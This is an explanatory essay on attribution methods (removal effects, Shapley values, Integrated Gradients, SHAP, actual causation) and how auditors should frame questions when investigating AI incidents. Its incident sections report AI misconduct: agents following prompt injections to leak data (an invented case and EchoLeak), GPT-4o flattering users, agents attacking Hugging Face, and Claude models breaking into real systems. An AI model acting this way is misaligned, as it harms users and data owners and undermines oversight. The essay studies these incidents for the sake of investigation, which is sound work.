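# Marginal and total attribution questions in audits of AI behaviour

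## What would change an output and what accounts for it

Attribution in machine learning means scoring how much each thing behind a model's output mattered. These may be words in a prompt, pixels in an image, training examples or parts of the network itself. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers use the same few techniques for all of them: altering something and watching the output, computing gradients, or fitting a simple linear model to the behaviour. Auditors of AI systems use the scores to decide what to fix and sometimes whom to hold responsible.

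"Mattered" has two meanings here, and something can matter in one sense but not the other. The marginal question is what would happen to the outcome if someone changed a specified factor and left the rest as it was. The total question is how the contributors together account for the whole outcome relative to a reference case.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with almost no mathematics in it. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

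C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

An extra dollar becomes 10 dollars in x2 but only 1.05 dollars in x1, so x2 is the better place for it, whatever the investor already owns. Suppose the investor has put 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 dollars in x2. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from x1 and 10,000 from x2. (The paper prints 1,000 for x2 by mistake; its own total is correct only with 10,000.) So x1 accounts for 91 per cent of the final capital, but this share doesn't show where to invest the next dollar, which would still earn much more in x2.

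### Slopes, removals and shares

A contributor is anything that can receive attribution, such as an input feature, a document, a training example or an agent. Its slope, called the gradient in calculus, is the rate at which the outcome changes when that contributor alone changes very slightly. The slopes above are 1.05 and 10.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that a slope has units of output per unit of input, while a share of the outcome has units of output. This difference is hard to see in the investment example because everything is in dollars. If x2 is recorded in cents, its slope falls from 10 to 0.1, below that of x1, while its share stays at 10,000 dollars. Ranking contributors by slope therefore makes sense only if a one-unit change in each is comparable.

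The removal effect of a contributor is the outcome with everything present minus the outcome with that contributor removed. The group removal effect is the same subtraction for a set of contributors removed together. A neural network usually needs a value in every input slot, so the experimenter has to replace a removed input with another value. Ancona and colleagues use zero; earlier work on images used a grey patch.

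The baseline is the reference case for the comparison, and it supplies the values that stand in for the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what happens without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an image model and, for a text model, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

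A share is the part of the outcome assigned to one contributor. All the shares must sum to the outcome minus the baseline outcome, a requirement called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check on the accounting, and a valuable one where people use the model's score as a number, as with an insurance premium. Other authors call it "summation to delta" or, in game theory, "efficiency". Removal effects do not have to meet this requirement, and their sum may equal the outcome, exceed it or be zero.

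### Two contributors, either sufficient or both necessary

One way to get shares that add up to the total change is to start from the baseline, switch the contributors on one at a time, and credit each change in the outcome to the contributor just switched on. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) studies this procedure for bank forecasts, where analysts have to explain why a figure changed from one run to the next. The shares add up exactly whatever the order. But when inputs interact, the amount credited to an input depends on its place in the order, and there is usually no reason to prefer one order over another.

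Lloyd Shapley's solution, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is to average over all the orders. Write N for the set of all contributors and v(S) for the outcome when only the contributors in S are present and the rest are at baseline. The Shapley value of contributor i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

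The square bracket is the amount i adds when it joins the contributors in S. The members of S can join before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining contributors can join after it in (|N| − |S| − 1)! orders, so the product is the number of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Dividing by |N|!, the total number of orders, turns the sum into an average.

*The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, states the theorem that this average is the only division of the full value that meets three conditions. Interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and, in a game that is the sum of two others, each player gets the sum of its shares in those two.

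With two contributors, A and B, the formula reduces to half of what A adds alone plus half of what A adds when B is already present. Here the outcome is scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

If either contributor alone is enough (a logical OR), A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its share is ½. If the outcome needs both (a logical AND), A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its share is again ½. The table also includes an additive system, in which each contributor supplies half of the outcome independently of the other.

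| System | Removal effect of A | Removal effect of B | Sum of removal effects | Group removal effect of A and B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Each adds ½ (additive) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

An auditor who is considering removing one contributor needs the single removal effects. Removing one contributor changes nothing in the OR row and stops the outcome completely in the AND row. Comparing the sum of these effects with the group removal effect is a quick check for interaction, because the two differ only if the contributors interact. The group removal effect also shows whether the outcome depends on A and B together, which single removals miss in the OR row. The shares divide up the outcome in a principled way, but they are the same in all three rows, so an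 auditor who has only "½ and ½" cannot tell whether removing A will do nothing, halve the outcome or eliminate it.

Jackson and colleagues also use the AND row to motivate Shapley's formula. If a group earns 1 together and any smaller group earns nothing, every member has a removal effect of 1, and there is not enough money to pay them all that much. Their slides include a less symmetrical case, in which two partners would earn 1 and 2 separately and 4 together. The removal effects are 2 and 3, which add up to one more than the partners have to divide. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 4.

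### When one number answers both questions

In an additive system, such as the investment model, the outcome is a sum of separate terms, one for each contributor. Removing x1 takes away only its own term, whichever other contributors are present. Every order of switching therefore gives x1 the same amount, so its share, which is the average over orders, equals its removal effect. This holds only if both use the same baseline. Someone who removes x1 by setting it to zero but computes shares relative to a typical customer's portfolio will get two different numbers.

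Multiplying a feature's slope by its amount gives its share of the output only when each term is a straight line, which is a stricter condition than additivity. Mamalakis and colleagues use the additive function sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slopes there are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, but the cosine term supplies the entire output. This accounting starts from an output of zero, which the input (0, π/2) would produce. If the baseline were (0, 0), there would be nothing to divide. Ancona and colleagues proved a related result about five common methods, one of which multiplies each input by its slope. All five correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features only where the model behaves linearly. The paper explains that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to represent how features interact.

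**Joint need** makes the effects of removing each source add up to more than the total. Air-quality researchers have for some time used separate words for the two questions. A source's "impact" is the change in pollution that follows from changing its emissions, and its "contribution" is the part of the existing pollution that comes from it. Clappier, Belis and colleagues (2017), in *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis*, work through a case with homes, farms and industry. Homes and industry each emit 100 units of fine particles directly. Farms emit only ammonia, which forms no particles by itself but makes 50 units with nitrogen dioxide from homes and another 50 with sulphur dioxide from industry, bringing the total to 300.

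Removing homes lowers pollution by 150, removing farms by 100 and removing industry by 150. These effects sum to 400, which exceeds the total of 300 because each jointly produced unit is counted in two of the removals. Adding each source alone to clean air gives 100, 0 and 100, which is 100 short of the total. Shapley's average over orders gives 125, 50 and 125. If a regulator used the farms' share of 50 to predict the effect of cutting farm emissions, the prediction would be half the true gain. Clappier and colleagues conclude that neither kind of method can replace the other once the system is nonlinear, although they allow that mild nonlinearity may be tolerable compared with the other uncertainties in such models. They add that a calculated impact holds only for the exact reduction simulated.

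Language models contain many joint terms of this kind. In the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text, the output is a sum of vectors multiplied by weights, and both may change between two runs. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies rises from 10 to 20, so that their product rises from 2 to 10. Of the increase of 8, the change in value alone would have produced 2, the change in weight alone would have produced 3, and the remaining 3 exists only because both changed. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for reasoning models, splits this remainder equally, which is the Shapley division for two contributors and here gives 3.5 to the value and 4.5 to the weight.

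**Redundancy** has the opposite effect, as in the OR row. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) analyses a market in which a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each, removing either right glove costs the group nothing. But each right-glove owner completes the pair in one of the six possible orders of arrival (the left glove, then their right glove, then the other), so each gets a sixth of a dollar, or 0.167, and the left-glove owner gets the other 0.667. Shapley contrasts this with the competitive price of a right glove, which would be zero.

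**Saturation** makes the slope differ from both the removal effect and the share, even when there is only one contributor. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 0 because a small change to x doesn't change the output. The removal effect and the share are both 1 because x accounts for the whole output.

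Marginal and total attributions can even have opposite signs. If the output is x(4 − x), the baseline is 0 and the input is 3, then the total attribution to x is +3, because the output rises from 0 to 3. But the output peaks at x = 2, and its slope at x = 3 is −2, so raising x further would lower the output.

The problem in this toy example is general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the shares from a complete and linear method can do no better than guessing at how the output responds to changes near the actual input. ("Linear" here means roughly that where features do not interact, each gets the share it would have got by itself.) Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used attribution methods, are both complete and linear.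 As in the toy example, a share depends on what the model does all the way back to the baseline, while the marginal question may concern only the last step. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result, which the values cannot show.

Different complete methods can disagree, so completeness does not settle the total question. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Their Integrated Gradients method credits the whole output of 1 to x1, the smaller input. Shapley's average gives each input ½, and they concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". For x2, the slope is 0, the removal effect is 1, and the share is 0 or ½ depending on the method.

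### Actual causes

After an accident, an investigator often has a different question, which is what in fact brought about the outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists call what brought about an outcome in a particular past case its actual cause. In the standard example, lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns down.

Under the simplest test, the "but for" test, lightning caused a forest fire if the forest would not have burned without it. This is a removal effect with a yes-or-no outcome, and it fails in the same cases as other removal effects. If the fire needed both the lightning and a match, the test counts each as a cause, but if either was enough alone, it counts neither, and the fire seems to have no cause.

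Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing it to apply under a contingency. The fire depends on the lightning if we imagine that the arsonist drops no match, so the lightning counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the match. Halpern and Pearl used a version with two arsonists in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains the idea this way.

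The details remain in dispute. When either the lightning or the match was enough to start the fire, the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) makes the two together a single joint cause and neither a cause by itself. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives the same result. *What caused what?* (2017) gives nearly the opposite result. It treats the two as a joint cause when the fire needed both, and when either was enough, it says one or the other was the cause but it is indeterminate which.

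Actual causation also depends on timing. In another stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Each throw has a removal effect of zero, because the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. A calculation that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke gives each throw a Shapley value of ½. Most people would say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle, but Halpern and Pearl's definition gives that answer only if the model includes variables for whose rock hit. An auditor can therefore correctly identify the actual cause of an incident without knowing whether removing it would have prevented the incident.

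Statisticians make a related distinction between the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens, in *Why ask Why?*, note that standard methods focus on the effects of causes and cannot in general define the causes of a particular outcome. They still defend searching for those causes as a way to check models and generate hypotheses.

### Clashing vocabulary

Researchers in this field use the same words for different things, and "marginal" causes the most confusion. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and methods that use a baseline "global", and they describe the global methods as giving the "marginal effect" of a feature. Their global class includes both one-at-a-time removal and methods that produce complete shares, so it covers both questions. Mamalakis and colleagues instead use "local" for explaining one prediction and "global" for finding the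 features that matter across all samples.

Shapley introduced his value as a player's "expected marginal worth" to a coalition formed at random, and textbooks speak of averaging "marginal contributions". Each bracketed difference in the formula is the answer to a marginal question, but about a different imagined situation. Only the removal effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), starts from the situation the auditor has, with everything present. The average of these differences is the answer to the total question.

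The term "total effect" misleads in the other direction, because a total effect is an answer to the marginal question. In mediation analysis, which studies how a cause works through intermediate variables, the term means the full change in an outcome that follows from changing one cause, both directly and indirectly. Auditors are likely to meet it in work on the internal components of networks, where Zhang and colleagues list mediation analysis among the standard methods.

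## Writing down the question before choosing a method

An auditor who picks a method first will get an answer to whichever question that method addresses. Writing the question down first is safer, starting by naming the decision the answer will inform and then specifying the technical details that make the question exact.

### Four kinds of decision

An invented case shows how much the decision matters. A company's AI agent sends customer records to a stranger. An email in the agent's inbox and a web page it was due to visit both contained hidden instructions to do this, a kind of attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Tests show that either text alone would have been enough to make the agent send the records. The activity log shows that the agent opened the email and sent the records before it loaded the page.

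| Decision | Question | Quantity needed | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | What change available to us would stop this? | Effect of each available change, alone and in combination | Removing one text does nothing; filtering out both stops the leak |
| Clearing a suspect | Does this factor play no part? | The factor's added effect in every combination of the others | Neither text is in the clear |
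| Apportioning | How much of the whole belongs to each? | Shares that sum to the outcome minus the baseline outcome | ½ to each text |
| Reconstructing an incident | What in fact brought it about? | The actual cause, which depends on the order of events | The email |

The repair question is marginal and starts from the current system. The candidates should be changes somebody can make. The company cannot stop strangers from writing emails, but it can filter incoming text or withdraw the agent's permission to send files. The auditor should test those changes directly, and test them together where one cause could produce the behaviour without the other. The auditor should also measure side effects, since withdrawing permission to send files would stop the agent from sending invoices as well as from leaking records.

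Showing that a factor played no part takes much more evidence than showing that it played one. In Shapley notation, factor i plays no part only if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is zero for every set S of the other contributors. A removal effect of zero shows this only for the set that contains all the others. Removing the email has no effect because the web page would have had the same effect as the email.

Adding a factor alone to the baseline tests only one more set of factors, so it can also mislead. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had made several changes at once. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought that together they might have caused this behaviour. If so, testing each change alone would not have linked any of them to the flattery.

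Even together, the two tests can miss a message's influence. Suppose an agent deletes a file if at least two of three messages ask for it, and all three do. Removing one message leaves two, so the agent still deletes the file. One message alone has no effect. Both tests therefore give zero for every message. Yet each message decides the outcome when exactly one of the others is present, and each has a Shapley value of ⅓.

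A Shapley value of zero also doesn't show that a factor has no effect if the factor can both raise and lower the outcome. Suppose a harm score is 0 with neither A nor B, 1 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 1 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 1, and adding it second lowers the score by 1. These changes average to a Shapley value of zero, even though A changes the score in both cases. A Shapley value of exactly zero shows that A has no effect only if A can never lower the score or can never raise it, and then only for the baseline and list of contributors that the auditor used.

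With ten candidate causes, fully checking one means testing it with all 512 combinations of the other nine. Auditors will usually have to limit themselves to combinations in which another cause could plausibly compensate for it or act jointly with it, and they should report which combinations they tested.

Apportioning suits decisions about how to divide something, such as compensation among data suppliers or liability among companies. The written question has to include both the baseline and the rule for dividing, because two complete methods can give different shares.

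Reconstruction relies more on records than on experiments, but a record of an action may not show why it was taken. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the follow-up work "model forensics" and notes that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

### The five entries of an attribution contract

"Why did the model write this?" is still too vague to compute. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that analysts state five things along with any attribution scores:

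- the score explained, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw number that the model turns into a probability);
- what the analyst holds fixed, meaning whatever stays at its actual value and cannot receive attribution;
- the target output, which may be one token, a sentence or a whole answer;
- the generation process, for example word by word from left to right, or, in a diffusion model, by refining a whole text over many steps;
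- the features eligible for attribution.

Nguyen's main example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Suppose an auditor wants to know why it wrote "noir". If all the earlier tokens are eligible, attribution concentrates on "Le chien est", the words the model has just written, because they help to predict the next word. If the auditor holds those words fixed and makes only the prompt eligible, attribution concentrates on "black". The auditor could also take the whole French sentence as the target, scored by the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The result then shows which parts of the prompt supported the translation as a whole. All three analyses use the same model, text and attribution method.

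Holding the earlier words fixed excludes any influence the prompt has through those words. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt mentioned a dog. If the prompt had mentioned a cow, the translation would have ended in "noire". With "Le chien est" fixed, the analysis leaves out this route from "dog" to "noir". Nguyen therefore notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the words already written, not to everything the model did at that step.

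In a second example, a model summarises a document and includes a fact that is not in it. An attribution map over the whole input puts most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The map shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one, so it does not establish that the model made the fact up from its own earlier text without any influence from the document. Nguyen calls this inference the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of treating attribution to a model's own tokens as if it answered a question about the prompt. To find out which passage of the document accounts for the invented fact, the auditor has to hold the summary fixed up to that point and allow only the document to receive attribution. The choice of question affects the repair, because the whole-input map points towards fixing how the model generates text, while the document-only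 analysis points towards a passage in the source.

Neither analysis shows whether editing that passage would have prevented the error, because an edited document might have led to a different summary from the first word. More generally, Nguyen points out that re-scoring the original text and generating a new one belong to different contracts. The table lists the paper's two contracts and adds one for the repair question.

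| | What helped predict the next token? | Which passage accounts for the false fact? | Which edit would prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of the false token | Log-probability of the false text | Proportion of new summaries with the false fact |
| Held fixed | Nothing | The summary up to the error | The instructions and model settings |
| Target | The false token | The false text | Presence of the false fact |
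| Process | One step of left-to-right generation | Left-to-right generation, along the original text | Left-to-right generation, started afresh |
| Eligible features | Document and summary so far | Document | Passages that an editor can change |

The contract has no separate entry for the baseline, so an auditor should add one and note whether the question concerns a single output or a rate over many. Nguyen also leaves open which contract to use in a given application, so the auditor has to decide that before choosing a method.

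### How far the scores moved

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices using OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, and 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each token the model wrote. This method adds up slopes from a baseline to the actual input.

When every token was eligible for attribution, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of it, the question 25 per cent, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which absorbs attribution but carries no content. These percentages count the size of each score and ignore its sign, so they are not shares of the output in the sense of completeness. They also come from short factual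 answers, and the split could be quite different in a long report or an agent's working notes.

Making the earlier tokens ineligible redistributed their 29 per cent and also reordered the prompt tokens. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Changing only the score had at least as large an effect. Rankings based on a token's logit had a correlation of 0.57 with those based on its log-probability and 0.62 with those based on its probability. The correlation between the probability and log-probability rankings was 0.47. These rankings can differ even though a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, because Integrated Gradients uses slopes along the path from the baseline. The slope of a probability is the slope of its logarithm multiplied by the probability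 itself, which changes along that path.

Two standard checks on an attribution method also disagreed in the experiment. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch blocks, which makes the output jump in a way that the gradients don't capture. The scores therefore don't add up to the total change in output. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap was 47 per cent of that change. When Nguyen held the router's choices fixed, the gap fell to 17 per cent.

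The scores are poor by the standard of completeness, but they did well when Nguyen removed tokens in order of attribution and watched the logit. The ranking beat random orders for 91 per cent of the target tokens, and for 78 per cent in the reverse test, which reveals the top tokens first. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to success in either test (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), though beating a random order is a fairly weak test. Nguyen concludes that analysts should judge a method by a test that matches its contract. These scores could help an auditor with the marginal question of which tokens to try removing, but they would be a bad basis for the total question of how to divide up the output.

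### What investigators ask after an incident

Most incident investigations start with looser questions. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three types. System factors are the parts of the agent that stay the same between uses, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled these factors, such as overlooking an input, misjudging its significance, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. This last category describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

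System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors act together to cause an incident, so they do not each account for a separate share of it. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues identify a system factor (the filters caught neither the hidden instructions nor the outgoing data) and a contextual factor (the email). The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden command from a user's request, or may have identified it and complied anyway. If the attack needed all three, removing any one of them would have stopped it. A repair team can use that to choose a fix, and percentages for the three types would not help it further.

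In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, called for independent investigations of misalignment incidents in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first covers the scope and character of the misbehaviour, including the conditions in which it occurred, the active safeguards, the agent's reasoning and any deception or collusion. The second covers root causes, in particular whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address those causes.

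METR's first chance to do this came within days, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mostly reconstructs events. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remediation, so the investigation could not address most of the questions in the root-cause group.

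Anthropic covered more kinds of question in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The table sorts some of the questions from these sources.

| Question | Who asks it | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards were active, and did the agents collude? | METR | Reconstructing |
| Did the model act on a real belief that its targets were simulated? | Anthropic | Reconstructing |
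| Would the planned countermeasures address the causes? | METR | Repair |
| Is Microsoft's patch for EchoLeak adequate? | Ezell and colleagues | Repair |
| Would current monitors have caught the behaviour? | Anthropic | Repair |
| Did the training environments encourage the behaviour? | Anthropic | Clearing a suspect |
| Did specific training runs reinforce the behaviour? | METR | Depends on the decision |

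The question in the last row is too ambiguous to answer as written. It could mean "Would the behaviour disappear if the developer retrained without this run?", which is a repair question, or "Can we rule this run out?", or "How much of the behaviour came from it?". METR also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. That is a marginal question too, but it is about how dangerous the model is and doesn't fit any of the four kinds well. None of the questions in the table is clearly about shares.

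The answers can be independent of each other, as Anthropic's findings show. The company believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting the connection would fix the problem, but the models also played a part, since the attacks needed both an open connection and a model that would use it. The UK's AI Security Institute treated the environment and the model separately after an incident in its own tests in July 2026. It tightened its test environments, then published an analysis of how alignment failures had contributed (AISI, 2026).

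For its most serious incident, Anthropic reran the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This undercut Anthropic's first account, from July, that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The closer look replaced a fairly benign explanation with a worse one, contrary to the usual pattern described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

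Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning (training by reward), but its rate did not rise, which Anthropic took as a sign that its training environments do not directly encourage it. This is weak evidence, because some environments could have raised the rate while others lowered it. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

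### Records to keep

The question also determines which records investigators need, and some are lost unless someone decides to keep them. Ezell and colleagues recommend three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Reconstruction depends on the state of each tool before and after the agent used it and on the logs, which should cover prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions and times. To answer a repair question, investigators need to run the system again, so incident reports should give the exact model version and settings such as random seeds. For questions about training, they need change logs for each version.

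Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for a default period and to extend that period if an investigation requires it. In 2025 Anthropic's default was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct an incident at one of those customers.

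METR's list of access goes further, according to The Decoder, and includes running the models involved, interviewing staff and using AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. This search can find data that may have contributed to the behaviour, but counting similar incidents does not measure their effect on the model. To measure that effect, METR suggests ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

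## Attributing a prediction to input features

Input features are the parts of a single input, such as the fields of a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a review. Researchers have many methods for scoring these features, and the scores often conflict, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that the scores conflict mainly because the methods measure different effects, rather than because some methods measure the same effect badly.

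A function of one feature is enough to show this. Suppose a lender scores applicants by their existing borrowing x, in thousands of dollars:

f(x) = min(x, 4 − x)

The score rises by one point per thousand dollars of debt up to 2,000 dollars (x = 2), because some debt gives an applicant a repayment record, and then falls at the same rate. The baseline is an applicant with no debt, who scores 0. An applicant who owes 3,000 dollars scores 1, and one who owes 4,000 dollars scores 0.

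### Five methods on one function

The **gradient** is the slope of the output at the actual input:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient answers the marginal question for a very small change, in points per thousand dollars, and needs no baseline. It is −1 at both x = 3 and x = 4, so borrowing slightly more would lower either applicant's score. The gradient can mislead about larger changes. It is also −1 at x = 2.1, but repaying 1,000 dollars would lower the score from 1.9 to 1.1, rather than raise it to 2.9 as the gradient suggests, because the repayment takes the applicant back past the peak. Two variants cover a slightly wider range around the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for such copies.

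**Occlusion** is the removal effect of a single feature i, with its baseline value x′ᵢ put in its place:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$$

Removing part of the input answers the marginal question for one specific and usually large change, with the result measured in points. The result is 1 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 4. It also depends on how much the experimenter removes at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

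**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the feature's amount:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Multiplying the slope by x converts the units to points and estimates the feature's share relative to a baseline of zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way back to zero. For the lender's function, it gives −3 at x = 3 and −4 at x = 4, which assumes that an applicant without debt would score 4. The true differences from the baseline are 1 and 0.

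**Integrated Gradients** replaces the slope at x with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to x:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The slope is +1 for the first two thirds of the distance from 0 to 3 and −1 for the last third. The average slope is ⅓, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a share of 1. From 0 to 4, the slope is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the share is 0. The auditor chooses the baseline and uses the method to answer the total question in points.

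**SHAP**, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley formula to features. The version in common use defines the outcome for a set S of features as the model's average output when those features keep their actual values and the others take values from a background dataset:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

SHAP also answers the total question in points, but its baseline is the average output over the background data. With one feature, that feature's share is the applicant's score minus that average. If nobody in the background data has debt, the shares are 1 and 0, as with Integrated Gradients.

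| Method | Question | Units | Baseline | At x = 3 | At x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Marginal, for a tiny change | Points per $1,000 | None | −1 | −1 |
| Occlusion | Marginal, for removing one feature | Points | Replacement value for that feature | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Total, exact only for linear models | Points | Zero | −3 | −4 |
| Integrated Gradients | Total | Points | One chosen input | 1 | 0 |
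| SHAP | Total | Points | Background data (here, all at x = 0) | 1 | 0 |

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree here only because there is a single feature. With several features, occlusion moves one to the baseline and leaves the others unchanged, whereas Integrated Gradients moves them all together. Ancona and colleagues saw the difference in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They deleted pixels from an image of a zero in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients lowered it more. Integrated Gradients had given high scores to the empty centre of the zero, where a single pixel probably matters little but many matter together.

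Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, offer a way to match methods to questions. They judge a set of scores Φ by how well it predicts the change in output when someone subtracts a change I from the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The best possible scores depend on which changes the test includes. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature, and the Shapley value for removing random sets of features with a particular weighting. Any complete method is optimal for moving the whole input to the baseline at once. For every method except the gradient, each feature's score must first be divided by the amount of that feature. An auditor can therefore decide which change matters and choose the method that best predicts its effect.

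### Two false inferences and a theorem

At x = 3 the share is +1, but raising x lowers the score. At x = 4 the share is 0, but the score still changes whenever x does. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against both inferences.

Their impossibility theorem treats reading the attribution scores as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature near x, and the alternative that it falls. The reader decides whether to reject the null using only the scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

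The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about. A black image or a typical training set easily meets this condition. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, for any method that is complete and linear,

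specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, which also sums to 1. Always rejecting the null gives 0 and 1, which has the same sum. "No better than random guessing" means no improvement on that sum.

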